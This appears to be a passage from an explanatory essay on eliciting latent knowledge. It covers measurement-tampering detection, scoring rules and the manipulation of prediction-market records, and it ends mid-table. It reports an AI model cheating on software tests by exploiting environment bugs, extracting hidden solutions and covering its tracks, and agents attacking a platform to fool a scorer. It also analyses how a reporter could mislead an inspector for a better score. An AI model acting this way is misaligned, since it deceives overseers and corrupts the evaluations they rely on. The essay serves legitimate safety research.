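Even an honest reporter would miss some influences. In one example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by someone who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. No one has replaced this person, and nothing in their life looks obviously wrong. The reporter might treat the advertisement's effect as chance, because nobody understands how it worked.

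Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the viewer with possible versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. If almost all of them think paperclips are a poor goal, the one who disagrees should carry little weight. This method replaces the actual verdict with those the person would have reached in other circumstances, so it uses possible records much as the philosophers do.

But an average over possible circumstances can mislead too. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people stay sane only in air like that in which they evolved, and that most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad. An average over all possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to, but they admit that the whole idea needs much more work. The idea also assumes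 that the AI's predictions are about real people, so a reporter would first have to rule out the actors, machines and moving pictures.

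## The case for checking how a record was produced

A reporter could rule out actors and moving pictures if it could identify how a reassuring record was produced. An inspector may write "present" after testing a real diamond or after testing a fake that passes, and the two log entries will look the same. People who favour checking how a record was produced accept that no score computed from the entries can separate the two cases. They hope to find the difference in how the predictor internally computes its forecast that the log will read "present".

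Friedl and colleagues give a reason to check how a record was produced. They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a system can learn how those mistakes arise, then every system that earns the best possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess. A method that also examines how a system computes its answers can treat two systems differently even when they give the same answers.

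### Why agreement between sensors is not enough

Suppose the vault has a camera, a set of scales and a hardness tester. Their readings normally agree because a diamond shines, has weight and resists scratching. If a thief takes the diamond and covers up the theft, the readings still agree, but only because the thief made them.

Suppose that 100 vaults are empty. In 20 of them, the thief has fooled all three instruments. In the other 80, each instrument wrongly reads "present" 10% of the time, independently of the others. Each instrument is then wrong in about 28 vaults, and all three are wrong together in about 20. Someone who knew only the 28% error rate and assumed the errors were independent would expect all three to be wrong in about 2 vaults, and would trust their agreement far too much. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*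 that methods for inferring a hidden cause from several measurements often assume independent errors. Agreement is good evidence that the readings have a common cause, but that cause may be tampering.

### Looking for a different reason

The Alignment Research Center hopes that the predictor's computation differs between real and faked readings. When the diamond is there, the predictor can infer its presence once and derive all three readings from that. When a thief has faked the readings, they agree only because the thief designed them to, so the predictor has to compute what the thief made each instrument show.

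Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that a model produces for a different reason than in trusted cases. Developers start with cases where they are sure nobody tampered, and look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts that the sensors will agree in those cases. For each new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the favorable forecast, and reject the plan if it doesn't. They don't need to find the part of the network that represents the diamond or label any examples of theft.

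This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A good detector should let through a plan to install a new kind of lock. The lock is an unusual input, but the camera still shows a diamond because there is one.

A check on how a record was produced can also flag a record that is true. A thief might install a false camera feed and then fail to get the diamond out, in which case the feed would correctly show the diamond as present. A tampering detector should flag this case, although a detector for missing diamonds should not.

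### Four tasks with known tampering

Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test whether such detection works. Each example describes a situation and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of one underlying fact. In the trusted examples, every measurement is correct. The untrusted examples include "fake positives", in which every measurement is yes but the true answer is no. Detectors can train on the measurements, but not on the true answers for the untrusted examples.

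| Task | Fact in question | Measurements | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is a "Diamond" object still in the vault after a short Python program runs? | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | 25,000 | 20% | 8% |
| Stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | 3,825 | 11% | 13% |
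| Text properties | Does a passage meet a certain condition? | Whether a rewritten passage has three features that the condition should trigger | 5,313 | 25% | 2% |
| Functions | Is a short program correct? | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | 10% | About 5% |

In one diamond example, the program's "protector" rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports a high shine and prints the word "Diamond". The "robber" then removes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness. All three measurements are positive, but the vault holds no diamond. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied both the auditor's findings and the true answer, so "truth" there means GPT-4's answer about what would really happen.

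The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, which gave them a small version of the vault's predictor. They then tried several ways of turning it into a detector:

- *Simple baselines.* One trains a model on the trusted set alone and hopes that it carries over. Another uses the predictor's own confidence that every measurement will be positive, in case it is surer about genuine cases.
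- *Probing for evidence of tampering.* A probe learns to tell untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other from trusted cases. The hope is that successful tampering looks like botched tampering on the inside.
- *Dirtiness probing.* A probe learns to tell trusted positives from all untrusted positives, real and fake. If the fakes are stranger, it should be more confident about them.
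- *Probing after concept erasure.* The researchers remove from the activations the direction that best separates "all measurements positive" from the rest, then train a probe on the trusted set. With that information gone, the probe may have to rely on the fact itself.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning.* The model keeps learning to predict each measurement everywhere, but learns to predict "all positive" only on cases that cannot be fake positives.

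### How well the detectors worked

The main score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen genuine positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the diamond task, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, all better than the simple baselines.

A detector with a score of 0.93 is useful but still makes many errors. Suppose its ratings of genuine and fake cases form two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that lets through 5% of the fakes would then reject about a third of the genuine cases. If one in five reassuring records were fake, as in the untrusted diamond examples, fewer than 2% of the accepted records would be fake. Developers also have to set the threshold without knowing which cases are fake. Roger and colleagues did this by fitting two bell curves to the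 unlabelled ratings, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes. The two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

To find out how much better a detector could do, they also trained one on the true answers. In their results section they say no method came close to this detector on the diamonds or the stories, but in their discussion they say some methods almost matched it on both. On the stories, the detector trained on true answers was nearly perfect, and the three probing methods beat the baselines but fell well short of it. Some baselines scored well below 0.5 there, meaning they tended to rate fakes above genuine cases.

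Results were worse on the other two tasks. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but stayed well below the detector trained on true answers. On functions, the baselines beat the specialised methods, and even the detector trained on true answers did poorly. The models were also bad at predicting the test results, so they may not have represented the programs well enough to contain hidden information about the programs' faults.

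The diamond scores also may not reflect knowledge about diamonds. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the detectors mostly used patterns in the generated programs. Exclusion fine-tuning raises a similar doubt, because a variant without a step central to the method's rationale scored 0.90, slightly better than the full method. The researchers also wrote all the tampering in the diamond task by hand, so no AI was searching for tampering that the detectors would miss.

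Newer scores on these four tasks are hard to find. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models that researchers had trained to err in marked contexts. They tried many kinds of internal feature and many ways of scoring how unusual a case was. Some detectors separated the cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests of them. Two years after the first benchmark, a developer with a new task would still have had little basis for choosing a detector in advance.

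### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other hidden facts

Roger and colleagues don't claim to have a way to elicit everything a model knows. They think tampering may be an easier case because it has two features a detector can use.

Failed tampering tends to leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will be inconsistent, whereas if it honestly tries to guard the diamond and fails, both cameras will show an empty pedestal. Botched tampering therefore provides examples that nobody has to label, and the best-performing probe was trained on such examples.

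The other feature is that the measurements agree for different reasons in genuine and fake cases. Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "Rob the Robot", who understands only how the predictor works on trusted cases. Rob traces how the predictor arrived at the first measurement and has to deduce the others. In a genuine case, he recognizes the step that computes whether there is a diamond, so he expects the other measurements to be positive too. In a fake case, he finds an unfamiliar computation and can't say what the other measurements will show.

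They call their view quite speculative and list several ways it could fail. Some kinds of tampering may never leave evidence, even when they go wrong. An extreme case would be Christiano's device that cuts the AI's power after any small change to its plan. The predictor might also handle all the harder cases with computations it never uses on trusted ones, and then Rob would find everything unfamiliar. Outsiders are another difficulty, because if a burglar attacks the cameras and the AI successfully defends them, evidence of tampering could easily have appeared, just as it could have if the attack had succeeded.

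The results partly fit their account. The methods did best on the diamond and story tasks, the two in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence. In the other two tasks, the measurements often disagree for reasons other than tampering. For example, a wrong program may pass some tests and fail others. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, so the results can't establish that this difference explains where the methods did best.

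### When the two routes look the same from inside

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more basic worry, that the predictor might reach the same forecast by two very different methods, with no efficient way to tell which one it used. ARC compares this to the Fermat test, a quick check for whether a whole number is prime.

To run the test, pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n and divide by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves 8 when divided by 15, so 15 fails. Every prime passes for every choice of a.

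A few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, or 561 − 1. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so the matching condition holds trivially. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons, and the result doesn't show which reason applies.

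Below a million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a randomly chosen number that passes the Fermat test for every a is almost always prime. This can fail when a search adds a condition that rules out the primes. For example, the smallest number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a is 561, a Carmichael number, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. Similarly, an AI that searches for a way to get good-looking footage may settle on tampering if that is easier.

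The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish primes from composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, such as 561, by also checking smaller powers. For 561, the numbers 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560. But people used the Fermat test long before they had the Rabin–Miller test, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from one to the other. Training might likewise find a predictor that, like the Fermat test, gives the same result for two different reasons, without finding a way to tell which reason applies.

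ARC knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. That is some evidence against the worry, though perhaps not much, since nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for examples. ARC's post gives a guess of about 20% for the chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

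If the worry is right, better records won't help, because there would be no honest reporter for training to find. This differs from scoring a reporter against an inspector's log, where an honest reporter exists but gets a worse score. The AI could tamper without knowing, in any ordinary sense, that it was doing so. ARC suggests looking at whatever proposes the plans instead of at the predictor. If the sensors are too hard to fool by accident, a proposer whose plans fool them must be aiming to tamper, and developers might be able to detect that aim. Another suggestion is to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, then monitor whether it still does.

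The benchmark can't settle this question, because Roger and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected a detector trained on true answers to succeed. That detector's near-perfect score on the stories shows that the difference could be detected in that model. The other scores measure how well people can find such a difference without the true answers.

### Separate variables for what someone says and what is true

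In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building the distinction into the training data. Their design, which develops a 2025 proposal called Scientist AI, rewrites almost every source as a report that somebody said something. The log entry becomes "the inspector wrote that the diamond is present", while "the diamond is present" is a separate statement with its own probability.

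Using separate variables for the diamond and the log entry removes one problem with scoring against records. A reporter that gives a single answer has to choose between the probability that the diamond is there and the probability that the log will show it. A predictor with two variables can assign 0.95 to the log entry and 0.05 to the diamond, and the log then gives it no reason to raise the diamond's probability.

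To make the second number refer to the diamond, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on records that enter the data as facts, namely direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have been run, and proofs. They also require the system to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever somebody claims X. One fact can explain what many people say in different words and languages, along with measurements and contradictions. They argue that a variable with another hidden meaning would explain all this less simply, so training should favour the intended meaning.

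In the vault, suppose "the diamond is present" had come to mean "an inspector would find a diamond". That reading explains inspectors' reports well. It does less well at explaining a police report that a thief was selling the stone while the inspectors were still logging a fake, so such reports favour the intended meaning. An undiscovered theft produces no police report, so in those cases the design depends on the meaning carrying over from discovered thefts. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they assume it without proof.

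Direct measurements need care too. If the system records a compromised camera's output as "the diamond is on the pedestal", the data will contain a falsehood labeled as fact. "The camera file shows a diamond" would be safer, because the system would still have to infer whether the diamond is there. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors in this sorting, and recommend data checks and more willingness to withhold an answer. They also accept that the design doesn't fully solve ELK, because the network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to systems like Scientist AI.

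The proposed tests include asking about the same claim in both forms, rewording and translating it, and checking whether the answers contradict each other. Another test would use subjects in which the training data contains mostly people's claims and few established facts. There don't seem to be published results yet. Consistency tests alone would miss a variable that consistently meant "an inspector would find a diamond". To catch that, testers need cases in which they know the inspector is wrong.

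### Staged tampering

Experimenters can deliberately make a record wrong while privately keeping track of the truth, as ARC's trusted operator does in the vault. Suppose they replace the diamond with a convincing fake in 50 of 100 vaults, let the usual inspector log all 100 as "present", and keep a sealed list of the swaps. If they score reporters against the inspector's log, a confident direct translator gets half the answers wrong and a reporter that predicts the log gets them all right. The results are reversed if they score against the sealed list instead.

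The experimenters could not have obtained those labels by waiting for the log to improve, because some thefts never reach it. The exposure rate on the sealed list is 100%, since the experimenters know the answer from the start. A reporter that predicts the sealed list would still pass, but a few dozen staged cases are enough to detect one that only repeats the inspector.

Engineers test physical tamper checks in much the same way. Nuclear inspectors need to know that nobody has altered their radiation detectors to hide a treaty violation. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes a check that runs one detector at many random settings and uses the measurements as a signature for judging another detector of the same type. The researchers tested the check on a representative tampering attempt they had prepared. Innocent differences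 in manufacture and wear also change a detector's output, so the check must not treat them as tampering.

The benchmark by Roger and colleagues is a kind of staged tampering. They had the code, so they knew whether each vault held a diamond, and they used that knowledge mainly to grade the detectors. They deliberately kept labelled tampering out of the trusted set. With a very capable AI, people may not be able to build a convincing fake and still understand the situation well enough to know the truth. Any private check they used to label the fake might be open to the same attack.

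They suggest two ways to get more training examples. People could stage partial tampering, which fools some of the measurements and is easier than fooling all of them. Developers could also train a model to tamper in a test environment where it can do little harm, which might turn up methods people would not have thought of.

Results from staged tests apply only to the kinds of tampering that somebody staged. If a detector catches all of 300 independent staged thefts, its miss rate for thefts like those is probably below 1%. That is very little evidence of how well it would catch a theft found by searching through millions of plans, particularly if the search rejected every plan that the detector would have caught.

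## Whether forecasters and AI agents follow or change the records that score them

Prediction markets show what people do when a record decides their reward. On Polymarket, a "Yes" share pays a dollar if the official resolution is "yes" and nothing if it is "no". Traders therefore have much the same incentive as a reporter scored against the inspector's log, though they sometimes have millions of dollars at stake.

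Polymarket leaves many of its resolutions to UMA, a system run by the holders of a digital token. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, typically $750 according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. The proposal stands unless someone disputes it with an equal deposit, in which case the token holders vote. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, point out that voters have an incentive to agree with the majority, which isn't always the same as reporting the truth. Voters are therefore trying to predict the same result that their votes decide. The system often works because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on, but if large holders visibly back a wrong answer, other voters may be afraid to oppose them.

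### Trading on the verdict

On 22 May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Under the rules, "Yes" would win if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" in that time (quoted in Protos, *Polymarket suitgate*, 2025). On 24 June he went to a NATO event in a dark jacket and trousers that seemed to be made of the same cloth. The BBC called it a black suit. Some traders disagreed because they thought it lacked traditional elements such as a tie (Wen, Zhou and Huang, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026). UMA had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

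Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and the question went to three votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the shares of voting power:

| Dispute | No suit, or no suit yet | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 94.00% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 94.55% | 5.44% |

The market resolved to "No" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. CryptoRank reported that "Yes" was at 2% shortly before the final review. The photographs were two weeks old by then, so the price can't have reflected much uncertainty about what Zelensky had worn. It was mostly an estimate of how UMA would vote, after two votes had gone heavily against "Yes". A forecaster who honestly reported being 90% sure that the outfit was a suit would have received a Brier penalty of 0.81, while one who ignored the clothes and copied the price would have received 0.0004. According to Digital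 Money Box's *Zelenskyy Suit Controversy Ends in “No” on Polymarket, Traders Cry Foul*, traders on a rival platform opened bets on how Polymarket's resolver would rule.

This doesn't show that the record was false, because whether the outfit was a suit may have no clear answer. The menswear writer Derek Guy joked that it was "both a suit and not a suit", and ARC excludes questions with no clear answer from the ELK problem.

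A better example of a wrong record is a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Trading totaled about $7 million. Liu and colleagues report that someone proposed "Yes" before any qualifying agreement existed, and that UMA settled on "Yes" even though someone else disputed it. A trader who had correctly judged that there was still no deal lost money.

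Sometimes a prediction market's format makes a true record impossible. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) mentions the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners. The market could pay out on only one of them.

### How often resolutions go wrong

Disputes are rare. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, counted 4,334 disputes and 2,123,464 proposed outcomes up to 1 September 2026, or about one dispute for every 490 proposed outcomes. Wen and colleagues, using data up to October 2025, found that users disputed 558 of 140,582 events, or about one in 250. The two studies count different things over different periods.

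Many disputes also correct mistakes. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. The rest ended in "yes" (25%), "no" (19%) or "unknown" (2%).

However, the dispute rate misses wrong resolutions that nobody disputes. In July 2025 the Houston Astros beat the Los Angeles Dodgers 18–1, but a $217,000 market paid out on the Dodgers. CryptoRank attributed this to a technical glitch and reported that nobody had disputed the result. Measuring how often this happens would require checking a random sample of undisputed resolutions against independent evidence, which nobody appears to have done for Polymarket. An expert did check a random sample for the automated resolver in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, and two of the four errors were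 questions that the resolver should have annulled instead of answering. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so a fair number of forecasts never get a usable record.

If wrong resolutions on Polymarket were as rare as disputes, a record predictor could beat a confident direct translator by at most about 0.002 per question on the Brier score. That is much smaller than the differences between the trained forecasters described earlier. The advantage would come mostly from a few contested questions, and to get all of it the model would have to identify in advance which ones would be resolved wrongly.

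Given only a market's rules and dates, the best of the four models that Wen and colleagues tested could tell which markets would end in a dispute 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Once a dispute had begun, models that could search the web did much better, and the best one matched UMA's final verdict in 232 of 259 markets using only information from before the decision. Because the study treats the verdict as the right answer, it can't show whether the models worked out what had happened or what the voters would decide. Some of the 27 mismatches may be cases where the model was right and UMA was wrong.

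### Altering the record

A trader can also profit by getting the record changed. Once it is clear what happened, shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing. Someone who buys a million of them at 2 cents each pays $20,000 and collects $1 million if the market is resolved to that answer anyway.

One way to arrange that is to control the vote. UMA's designers meant this to cost more than any attacker could gain, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 3,029 disputed markets, using the money still bet on each market to estimate the possible gain. In 24 of them, the estimated gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote, though this doesn't mean that anyone attacked those markets. Rahman and colleagues found that the top five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the top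 thirteen held more than 65%, enough to pass a result.

Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone appeal a vote to a more trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the stakes of people who voted for a false answer. This checks how a record came about, but it depends on the reviewer getting the answer right. It also can't handle questions like the one about the suit, which have no correct answer.

It can be easier to interfere with the source the resolver consults. According to investingLive (2025), traders bet about $1.3 million in November 2025 on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The bet depended on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington. Under the rules of a similar market for the end of November, reproduced by Struct, "Yes" won if the map shaded the whole town red.

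Just before the first market closed, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened. ISW (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and said it had removed the change before the next day's work began. The bet still paid out. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported possible profits of up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents a share, and said the institute had removed an employee. The timing suggests that the edit was connected to the bet but doesn't prove it.

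The next suspected case involved a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings settled Polymarket bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The readings jumped on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. The second jump took the reading to 22°C, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one user won $21,398 on that exact figure. Meteorologists concluded that the rise could not have been natural. Météo-France, the national weather service, told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Reports from that spring did not establish who was responsible or how they did it. If someone warmed the sensor, this was tampering in the same sense as in the vault.

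In the third case, Emanuel Fabian of the *Times of Israel* reported on 10 March 2026 that a missile had landed in an open area outside Jerusalem during an Iranian attack. Traders had bet $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, according to CTech's *How a $14 million Polymarket bet*. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) writes that some of them threatened to kill him if he didn't rewrite his report. NDTV reported that he briefly considered revising the story but then stood by it.

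People outside the markets noticed all three cases. Weather enthusiasts flagged the temperature spikes, the institute found the false edit on its own map, and Fabian published the threats. Alterations that nobody noticed would not be listed here, so these cases are little evidence of how common alterations are. Betting profit is also not the only motive. ISW (2026) counted at least 35 videos between June and August 2026 that it suspected had been altered with AI, part of a Russian effort to make soldiers appear to have raised flags in places they had not reached. Anyone mapping the war from such footage could make a false entry without knowing it was false.

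### AI agents and automated scorers

The AI equivalent of the inspector's log is often a program that checks whether a model has completed a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses such tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes how the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270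 hours, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

The higher figure mostly shows how well the model could satisfy the scorer, by whatever means. The lower one could be too high, if METR missed some of the cheating and counted those runs as successes, or too low, if the model cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. That August, METR (2026) also traced an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely to the agents' efforts to understand and fool an automated scorer.

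This is good evidence that capable agents will sometimes try to change the record when they have access to it. It is weaker evidence about a reporter, which only answers questions. An agent on a software task can run commands, search the files and change the code that checks its work, but a reporter can influence the record only through what people do after they read its answer.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

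People can also win a bet by making the event happen. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, large orders began to arrive on Binance, the biggest Bitcoin exchange, in the last ten seconds of each period. Net buying or selling in those seconds rose by about 50%. When the outcome was close, about a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders were not a response to news.

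Dai and colleagues then looked at the 10% of periods with the largest final bursts of trading. A side that the market gave a 90–100% chance of winning just before the end normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when one of these bursts went against it.

In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the final ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect. In the suspicious periods, 921 suspected manipulators made $7.4 million during the 79 days before the change and $8,000 during the 79 days after it. Dai and colleagues had selected these accounts by their earlier profits, so some decline in profits would be expected anyway, but the unusual trading before the close also largely disappeared.

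These traders didn't falsify the record, because Bitcoin's price really was higher for a few seconds. A forecaster can have a similar effect without trading if people act on its forecasts. For example, a public forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of forecasting its name.

A proper scoring rule does not guarantee honesty when a forecast can change the record that scores it. Suppose announcing a probability p makes the probability of a "yes" in the record 0.1 + 0.8p. Then 0.5 is the only forecast that is accurate once people have heard it, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

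| Announced probability | Probability that the record reads "yes" | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast has the worst score in the table. The expected loss for a forecast p is 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)², so the forecaster does better the further p is from 0.5. An extreme announcement is slightly inaccurate, but it makes the outcome much easier to predict.

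The calculation is the same whether the forecast changes the event or only the record. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, and the inspector reads the reporter's forecast before visiting the vault. A confident "present" leads to a quick glance and a 90% chance that the log reads "present". A confident "missing" leads to a careful search and a 10% chance that the log reads "present". The true answer and the false one both have an expected loss of 0.10. If the inspector is a little more careless, so that the chance is 0.15 + 0.8p, where p is the forecast probability of "present", the expected loss is 0.05 for the false answer and 0.15 for the true one. The reporter then scores best by giving the false answer, because it makes the inspector search less carefully.

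A model can exploit this only if it accounts for its own influence, which it may not do. If developers simply adjust the forecast after each round to match how often the recorded answer was "yes", a forecast of 0.9 in the first example becomes 0.82, then 0.756, and approaches 0.5. Most forecasting models also train on questions that have already resolved, so their answers can't affect the outcomes. The risk is greater when a system trains on live questions and people act on its forecasts.

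### Protecting the outcome from the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system scored only when nobody reads its answer. After the system answers, a random device determines whether the answer is erased before anyone reads it. If the answer is erased, an automatic process later scores it against the outcome. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system gets a fixed reward. The system therefore can't improve its score by influencing its readers.

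This has two drawbacks. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions produce only about 100 scores. The answer also forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. Suppose the diamond is gone, and an inspector who has seen no forecast logs "present" 70% of the time. The best answer is then 0.7. When the inspector reads it, the chance of logging "present" becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.66, so the forecast is off by 0.04. That error may be tolerable, and the reporter no longer has a reason to mislead the inspector. But the reporter still gives a 70% chance that the diamond is present, because that answer has an expected loss of 0.21, while the true answer, 0, has an expected loss of 0.70.

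Another approach keeps every score and changes the scoring rule. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study forecasters who account for how their forecasts influence the outcome. They prove that the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster will believe after announcing it. In their simulations, this error was often more than 5–10%. They show that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions if the forecast's influence is limited, but prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

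One such rule gives a score of e^(Kp) × (1 + K(R − p)), where R is 1 if the record reads "yes" and 0 otherwise. A larger K increases the penalty for inaccuracy relative to the benefit of a predictable outcome. With K = 40, the best announcement in the first example is 0.6, and the record then reads "yes" with a probability of 0.58. With K = 400, the two numbers are 0.51 and 0.508. The rule would be awkward in training, because even with K = 40 the factor e^(Kp) is more than 10¹⁷ times larger at p = 1 than at p = 0, so forecasts of unlikely events would hardly count. In the vault, a reporter scored this way would be nearly right about the log, but would give a 60% or 51% chance that the diamond is there when the thief has taken it.

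*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the incentive by making forecasters compete. Each one's reward is its own score minus its rival's, so neither gains from making the outcome easier for both to predict. In the example, suppose the chance that the log reads "present" depends on the average of two forecasts. If both forecasters say 0.5, each has an expected loss of 0.25. If one switches to 1, the average rises to 0.75 and the chance to 0.7, so its expected loss rises to 0.30 while its rival's stays at 0.25. Neither can do better by exaggerating. But the rule also penalizes a forecaster that switches to 0 because it knows that the diamond is gone. The chance that the log reads "present" falls to 0.3, and the truthful forecaster has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for its rival.

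## Which answer a model learns when truth and record agree

In those examples the truthful answer loses points because the log is wrong. On most questions the log is right, so the direct translator and the record predictor give the same answers and get the same score. If developers could train only on such questions, the score would favour neither reporter. Which one the model learned would depend on which is easier to learn, and on whether the predictor represents the truth at all.

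### Making the honest reporter cheaper

Christiano and colleagues look for a property other than accuracy that separates good reporters from bad ones. Developers could add a penalty to the training loss for the property that marks a bad reporter. Since the reporters are equally accurate, training should then produce the one with the smaller penalty.

One such property is complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator only has to encode how the predictor represents the things people ask about. If developers only want to ask about diamonds, the translator could be very short.

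But the size of the human simulator is fixed, while the translator grows as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe how a person reasons, and 100,000 bits to translate across each layer of abstraction, such as from atoms to molecules or from molecules to solid objects. With four layers, the translator needs 400,000 bits and has the smaller penalty. With a dozen, it needs 1.2 million, so the human simulator has the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues admit that a predictor reasoning in low-level physics isn't a realistic case, and that the physical world has a limited number of layers. But they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

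Developers could also penalize computation. A human simulator has to work through a person's whole chain of reasoning to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This advantage might grow with the predictor, since a larger predictor does more computation that the translator can reuse. The penalty fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation. Adding very hard questions doesn't necessarily help, because both reporters might fail on a question that depends on breaking a code. Christiano and colleagues still find this counterexample more hopeful than the one for complexity, because a clever choice of questions might make translation the method that needs the least computation.

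Both penalties target the human simulator and may do nothing against a record predictor. If the predictor already forecasts the inspector's log, a reporter can copy that forecast. Copying needs no model of a person and hardly any computation, so a penalty on either could favour the record over the truth.

### Reading the answer early

A third penalty looks more promising against a reporter that copies the log. The predictor computes its forecast of the log near the end, "downstream" of the events in the vault. Developers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, then penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, or it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

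This should work for the screen that rips after the theft, but not for the robber who makes detection impossible before deciding whether to steal. The table shows why, assuming the predictor processes events in the order they happen.

| | Screen that rips | Detection prevented first |
|---|---|---|
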